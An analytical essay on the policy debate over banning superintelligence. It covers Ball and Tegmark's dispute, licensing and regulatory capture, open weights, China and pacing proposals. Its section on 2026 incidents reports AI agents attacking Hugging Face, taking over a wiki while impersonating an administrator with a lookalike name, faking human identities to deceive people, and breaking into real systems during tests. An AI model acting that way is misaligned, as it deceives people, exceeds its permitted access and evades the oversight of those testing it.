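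Later in the debate he said he feared such an arrangement would leave a small number of people in control of a tool of violence, without real democratic legitimacy. Below them would be a middle class living off legal privileges, and below that a large underclass with little practical say in anything. He called this kind of tyranny his main nightmare and thought many regulatory regimes, including licensing, would make it substantially more likely.

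This explains why the "until proven safe" clause troubled Ball and why he says he would have stayed silent about a permanent ban. A permanent ban would need at least as much policing as a temporary one, which suggests that policing is not his main worry. Mowshowitz suspects that Ball is wrong about how he would have reacted, but the reasoning is clear enough. A permanent ban gives nobody a reason to authorise a research monopoly.

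The argument that the clause would lead to a monopoly is weaker than it looks, because the Statement contains no exemption for an approved group. Governments could apply the prohibition to everyone, including themselves, and wait for evidence from weaker systems. Simeon, a commentator whose reply Mowshowitz summarises, thinks developers can prove a system safe before building it. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Tegmark said that he and three MIT students had estimated how often a popular scheme for supervising smarter systems would fail, and found that it usually did. Such work can rule out a bad plan without anyone building the dangerous system, but it is much less able to confirm a good one. Ball is probably right that scientists would want some evidence from a system close to superintelligence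 before they agreed that a plan was safe.

Supporters of a ban therefore have to choose whether to exempt research. Without an exemption, the ban may in practice last forever. If they include one, governments have to decide who gets it, and Ball's worry applies, though governments could authorise several competing groups and have outsiders inspect them all.

Simeon also replied that countries already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power. Tegmark's comparisons support him. The US drug regulator and aviation regulators judge the products of competing companies but don't make any themselves, and none of them answers to a world authority. But these agencies can work country by country because a bad medicine mostly harms people where it is sold. An uncontrolled superintelligence would not stay in the country that approved it, so national rules would leave each country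 exposed to whatever the least strict country allowed.

Nuclear technology is a closer comparison on that point, and it partly supports Ball. International inspectors check civilian nuclear material without governing anyone. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. This has given the five a lasting privilege, although they did not become a single tyranny.

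Mowshowitz objected that Ball and Sriram Krishnan offered only two options, building superintelligence as soon as it becomes possible or giving a global organisation unchecked power. He thought there were others, and found it strange to prefer the first even if there weren't. Scott Alexander likewise asked why even the kind of ban Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing.

Doing nothing also concentrates power. António Guterres told the General Assembly in September 2026 that governments were losing power to "a handful of private corporations and individuals" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). Tegmark said Bernie Sanders and other signatories feared a small clique in San Francisco for the same reason. Ball can answer that companies compete and have no armies, whereas a state monopoly would combine the technology with legal force. This difference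 is serious, but it would matter less if one company got so far ahead that the others could no longer compete.

### Who would capture a licensing agency

Tegmark's practical proposal is an approval agency, so Ball spent much of the debate on how such agencies behave. He thought an AI regulator would start with catastrophic risks and then take on other purposes, because useful AI threatens many established businesses and professions. He expected those groups to use the agency as a "cudgel" against models that harm nobody but them. An obvious demand would be that a model must not cause job losses.

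He illustrated this with two imaginary panels. He wouldn't support a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote publicly on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would not worry much about the results. He expected the justices to vote nine to nothing in favour of a useful future model. But he thought a panel of union representatives and other stakeholders might well block the same model if asked whether it might be dangerous or eliminate jobs.

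Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He said he would be very happy to begin with a single requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a model won't overthrow the US government. The two men are therefore fairly close, but they still disagree about whether the mandate would stay narrow. Tegmark's account of the signatories suggests that it might not. He said some signed because of loss of control, others because they feared that workers would end up dependent on handouts, and religious leaders because of human dignity. The Statement's demand for strong public buy-in would give people with all these concerns a say. That may be right in a democracy, but it could also mean that an agency set up to prevent catastrophe ends up protecting jobs.

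Ball also complained that regulators preserve the assumptions of the period that created them. In his account, the US drug regulator was built on the idea that a disease is much the same in everyone who has it, so it asks for trials on large groups and looks at average results. Researchers now think that one patient's cancer differs from another's and may need a personalised treatment, which such trials are badly suited to test. The system is hard to change because many people depend on it, including those who run the trials.

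When Tegmark asked whether Ball would therefore close the agency, Ball said that it needed profound reform but did not argue for abolishing it. His example shows that requiring approval has drawbacks, which Tegmark never denied, but it doesn't show that they outweigh the benefits. The example is still a particular warning for AI, where a rule can go out of date within a couple of years instead of several decades.

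The charge of regulatory capture concerns a different beneficiary, the leading AI companies. A large company can afford the lawyers and safety tests that a licence requires, while a start-up may not be able to. This worry is behind Kratsios's remark about entrenched incumbents and David Sacks's question to Ball about regulatory capture, and it is reasonable as a concern about licensing. Roytburg reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in September for independent evaluators to have complete access to frontier labs, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly supported the call. A company might support this because it is worried or because it expects to cope with the rules better than its rivals, and we can't tell which from its support alone.

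The charge fits a real prohibition much less well. A ban on superintelligence would hurt the companies closest to building it most, and would prevent them from selling the product many of their investors are paying for. They would gain only if they received exemptions, which leads back to Ball's question of who is authorised.

### The open-source case

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a version of the open-source case against licensing in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They published it in April 2025, before either appeal, so they were responding to the general approach rather than the wording of the appeals.

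Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "nonproliferation" for policies meant to limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licensing and restrictions on open weights. They doubt such limits can hold, since the knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. They also think the attempt makes society more fragile. If only a few companies may offer powerful models, everyone depends on those companies, and a single flaw or break-in can do damage everywhere. They prefer resilience, which means accepting that bad actors will get capable AI and strengthening defences against them. Defenders need good models for this, and open weights give them access.

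No prominent open-source advocate seems to have answered either the Statement or the Red Lines Call by name. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, could have done so when he briefed the Security Council in September 2026 or when he joined Hendrycks and Hodak on the DealBook panel. According to Constantin, he explained on the panel how his company had used AI to fight back against the July attack. That experience supports the argument for giving defenders capable tools, though not specifically for open weights. The advocates also have some support from the US government. In New Delhi, Kratsios recommended American open-source models to countries that want to adapt AI to their own languages, and a strict licensing system would work against that policy.

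Resilience is a convincing answer to misuse that society can survive and learn from, such as fraud and most hacking. It is a poor answer to the danger that worries the Statement's supporters, who expect no second attempt after losing control of a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that picture of AI, so the dispute over open weights rests largely on the same disagreement about danger that divides Ball from Tegmark. Whoever is right, a developer can't take back a dangerous model after publishing it, while a government that restricts open weights too early can lift the restriction, even if Ball's account of the drug regulator suggests it will be slow to do so.

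## What a prohibition would cost, and what critics want instead

Even a prohibition that legislators could define and inspectors could enforce might do more harm than good. Critics mostly point to the lost benefits of more capable AI and the advantage China would gain by carrying on alone. Dean Ball also objects to the timing, because he thinks governments write better rules once people have some experience of a technology.

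### The benefits a ban would give up

In ITIF's statement on the Sanders-Casar bill, Daniel Castro argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families, and that safety research and testing should continue alongside development. He contrasted tangible benefits with speculative dangers, but the tangible benefits come from existing models. A ban on superintelligence would give up the possible benefits of future models, which are as much a prediction as the dangers. Castro's case is stronger against the bill than against the Statement, because the bill's list of precursor traits probably covers current models too.

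Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, accepts that advanced AI will save lives but argues in *Stop!* (2026) that this doesn't require general superintelligence. He says developers could build specialised systems such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars, and that businesses have barely begun to use the models they already have. Max Tegmark made a similar case in his debate with Ball. He said self-driving cars could soon save over a million lives a year, and that he would much rather get safe superintelligence in 20 years than race to build it in three.

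This reply has become somewhat weaker since then. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Some of the largest scientific gains now come from the kind of general model that a strict ban would stop.

A more radical version of the argument is that a pause might never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long-run fall in the cost of computing, and to the rapid growth of investment. Because investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, a pause would break the momentum and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little funding, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress. As evidence that investors scare easily,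 wolajacy cites the market fall in November 2026 over Jensen Huang's position as head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

That episode also suggests the opposite, that investment could recover after a pause. The market fell so far that President Trump intervened to get Huang reinstated, so a government that wanted AI investment back would probably work hard to revive it. The chips and published research would still exist. A long pause would probably cut investment sharply, but it is much less likely to end it for good. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, compares the worry that it would to that of a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again.

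Accelerationists also disagree about how easily development could be stopped. Mindplex's reply to the Statement called a ban futile because financial and military interests in superintelligence are too strong for any petition to stop. If so, the same interests would restart development after a pause, but a ban could work if investment is as fragile as wolajacy thinks.

wolajacy's slogan, "if no one builds it, everyone dies", reverses the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book. The thought is presumably that people alive today will die of age and disease unless superintelligence cures them. A rough calculation shows how much risk would justify a delay. About 62 million people die each year, out of a little over eight billion. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then cost about 0.75% of the people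 now alive, so it would be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations would make the required cut far smaller.

In the debate, Ball put the chance that AI takes control of the world and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Even if a year's delay eliminated that risk, it would save fewer than a million lives on average, so he should reject the delay if superintelligence would prevent even 2% of deaths. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% without something like an approval agency, and on that estimate many years of delay would be worth it. Because their risk estimates differ so much, they could disagree about a ban even if they agreed about what AI might do for medicine.

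Mindplex also argued that only "good" superintelligence can protect people from the bad kind, by finding and neutralising rogue systems as antivirus software does with viruses. This assumes that somebody can build a reliably good superintelligence, which the Statement's supporters doubt. The article also called for international cooperation and robust governance, although it had just argued that no Western leader would risk falling behind.

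### What China would do

Castro also objected that the bill would give Beijing a strategic advantage. He argued that China wouldn't stop just because the United States did, and that a decisive Chinese lead would damage American security without removing the underlying risks. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, had made a broader version of this argument in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), an article answering Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on data-centre construction. He wrote that no amount of regulation will stop AI development, and that slowing innovation would let China write the rules for the next century. He also opposed full-speed development, and proposed steering the industry through job-training tax credits and faster permits for data centres that protect local electricity customers.

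The argument works only if China would carry on, if the leader would gain a decisive advantage, and if that advantage matters more than a danger both countries share.

Tegmark doubts that China would pursue AI all the way to superintelligence. He said the Communist Party likes control and would never let a company build something with a significant chance of overthrowing it. As evidence, he said Elon Musk had told him about warning senior officials in spring 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country. Tegmark said China produced its first AI regulations within a month. But China already had binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and had published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, before Musk's visit at the end of May. Musk's warning therefore doesn't explain Beijing's readiness to regulate AI, though that readiness does support Tegmark's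 general point.

Two Chinese statements from November 2026 are better evidence. The country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. They make it hard to argue that Beijing ignores the danger. But neither commits China to stopping anything, and China abstained from the 21-country appeal in September. Castro is probably right that China wouldn't stop just because America did. That is a good argument against a purely national ban, but it doesn't show that China would refuse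 a mutual one.

Some supporters of a pause would test China's intentions. Dario Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project responds that he would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If Beijing seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development, but as slowly as the United States could without losing the race.

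Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes something similar for companies. One laboratory would stop training frontier models, move its staff to safety and product work, and resume if no other laboratory followed. Stopping first therefore doesn't have to mean losing, though it uses up some of the lead. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so his plan depends on an agreement.

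Tegmark challenged the idea of a decisive advantage by separating two races. In one, countries compete for economic and military dominance, and can win with powerful tools they control. In the other, they compete to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control, which he called a "suicide race". This is a good reply to the assumption that the first country to build superintelligence will command it. The distinction is less helpful before superintelligence exists, because the general models that give a country an economic lead also speed up research towards superintelligence. A government trying to win only the first race would have to decide when to stop, without knowing whether its rival would stop at the same point.

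Ball's own views also give reason to doubt a sudden, decisive lead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that AI would take considerable time to change the physical world because organisations replace equipment slowly. He noted that some American nuclear submarines won't retire until the 2050s and that the armed forces were struggling to integrate even current AI. He was disputing stories of an overnight AI takeover, but his argument also suggests that a country with the best model would need years to turn it into military dominance. Cyberattacks are an exception because they don't depend on replacing equipment.

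Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger AI poses to every country also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Ball said America would lose a great deal by slowing down while others continued, but he didn't base his case on that. He said a world dominated by China would be bad, but "it's not the worst possible thing", and he feared tyranny more.

The think tank RAND has suggested a "Freedom of Action" strategy, summarised in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), under which the United States would seek an advantage over rivals while also building technology to verify possible agreements. A lack of inspection tools would then be less of an obstacle if an agreement became possible.

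### Regulating after experience

In the debate Shapira hosted, Ball described how America has usually regulated new technology. People build something and use it widely, and when it hurts someone, the victim sues. Companies and other groups gradually agree on technical standards based on what went wrong, and governments eventually make some of those standards law. Ball wanted AI to follow the same course. He thought a company should be free to release a new system unless it acted with gross negligence or reckless disregard, and noted that people were already suing AI companies over physical harm linked to chatbots.

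He thinks officials who write standards before anyone has experience tend to produce unrealistic and burdensome ones. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, quotes him as saying that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive".

Ball conceded that liability fails for the largest disasters. If someone used an AI model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, a lawsuit could bankrupt OpenAI and still leave most victims without compensation. Tegmark pointed out that nobody would be left to pay after human extinction. Ball agreed that such extreme risks are a classic case for public policy beyond lawsuits. For biological weapons, he relies on physical checks, such as the DNA-order screening he worked on in the White House. But these checks don't cover an AI system that gets out of control, because it may never need to order anything from a laboratory.

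On Ball's own forecasts, standards for general AI models could also easily arrive too late to govern the first superintelligence. He expected them to develop over the next decade or longer. When Tegmark asked whether they might come after superintelligence, Ball answered, "Maybe. Yes." In the interview he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or 90%, and thought five to ten years was plausible.

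Ball can accept this because he thinks a takeover is very unlikely. He doubts that intelligence alone solves every problem, and he expects an AI seeking power to behave more like a successful business than an invading army, because creating wealth works better than violence. He also argues that people have long used computers to make better computers, and iron to make better iron, without any runaway process. And he thinks the leading companies would call the US government rather than release a model that seemed likely to overthrow it.

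Tegmark replied that earlier feedback loops were slower because people were part of them. He compared AI research without people to a nuclear chain reaction. He also argued that companies with good sense can still sell something harmful without knowing it, as the makers of thalidomide did. Tegmark accepts learning from mistakes for most technology, including most AI. Societies could add seat belts and fire codes after people had died, but they restricted hydrogen bombs without waiting for private citizens to misuse them. He puts superintelligence in the same category as hydrogen bombs, because the first serious mistake might leave nobody able to correct it.

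In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) is even less willing to wait for experience. He puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Nobody has a method to settle whether his figure or Ball's is right, but people can reject Ball's approach without believing Irving. A 1% chance would be 100 times Ball's estimate, and very few regulators would accept that risk for any other product.

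### The evidence of 2026

The events of 2026 bear on Ball's claim that companies would hold back a dangerous model. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes two further incidents. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. Some edited under an administrator's name with one letter replaced by a Cyrillic lookalike. In the other, agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing created fake human identities to deceive people.

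Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in those four cases.

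None of this shows that an AI wants to take over, and Glyn Moody is right to object to the word "rogue". Ball could also say that the system worked, because the damage was limited, people found out, and the companies could fix their tests. But he had assumed that the danger comes at release, when executives can weigh the evidence and decide against it. Several of these incidents happened during tests meant to produce that evidence, and OpenAI was slow to notice the July escape, so it couldn't have alerted the government until then.

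The speed of research is a second problem for learning from experience. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) is sceptical, noting that Anthropic commissioned the report, redacted the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic also warned investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #193*. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements in a filing, so the company had reason not to exaggerate.

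Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to 12 months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz considers superintelligence in 2027 a substantial possibility but warns against treating it as the expected outcome.

Ball's method could run into trouble even if Christiano is wrong. A lawsuit takes years, and a technical standard often takes longer. If new models arrive every month or two, courts and engineers will be learning from systems that laboratories replaced long ago.

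### Ball and the pacing letter

Ball had raised this possibility in early 2026 in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. He wrote that automated research might only bring noticeably better models every one or two months, or might lead to superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years of starting in earnest. He thought something in between was most likely but called both extremes "live possibilities".

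Ball still opposed imposing safety standards at that point, because he doubted that officials could design any better than the laboratories' own practices. But he was unhappy that the public had to trust the companies' claims about safety. New laws in California and New York required large developers to publish safety plans but provided no way to check whether the developers followed them. Ball compared this to requiring companies to publish accounts without having auditors. He wanted private expert bodies, overseen by the federal government, to verify what laboratories say about their safety and security. Even without a new law, an insurer could require such checks before covering a laboratory. Ball disclosed that he held a small stake in an AI insurance start-up and advised an organisation working on AI verification.

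In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Ball, who was working at OpenAI by then, also signed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes him explaining that he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Ball wants to prevent an extreme acceleration, not to stop progress or return to the pace of 2025.

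The letter asks for the ability to slow down, whereas the Statement asks governments for a prohibition now. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this ability "capability restraint" and defines it as the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it. Someone can support building that ability while hoping never to use it. With pacing tools, development would continue by default and people who wanted a slowdown would have to make the case for it, while the Statement puts that burden on those who want to build.

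Ball's signature is therefore consistent with his opposition to a ban, but it is harder to reconcile with purely reactive regulation, because preparing to slow an acceleration that hasn't fully arrived means acting before the harm. It also raises his old question of who would be in charge. Samuel Hammond, an economist who favours pacing, suggested an industry consortium that would share safety practices, pay for outside testing and enforce agreed delays, under a narrow exemption from competition law. He would address China only after American companies had solved the problem among themselves. Small competitors might see a resemblance between a group of leading companies with legal permission to coordinate and the global government cartel Ball warned about, though the two are different.

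Ball says that with "even moderate prudence" things will probably go extraordinarily well, though he thinks moderate prudence across a whole civilisation would take a very large effort. Mowshowitz agrees that such prudence would be far better than what exists now, but doubts it would be enough, because he expects superintelligence to be much more powerful than Ball does. Even so, he didn't support a full pause in August 2026 either, but he said that could change quickly.
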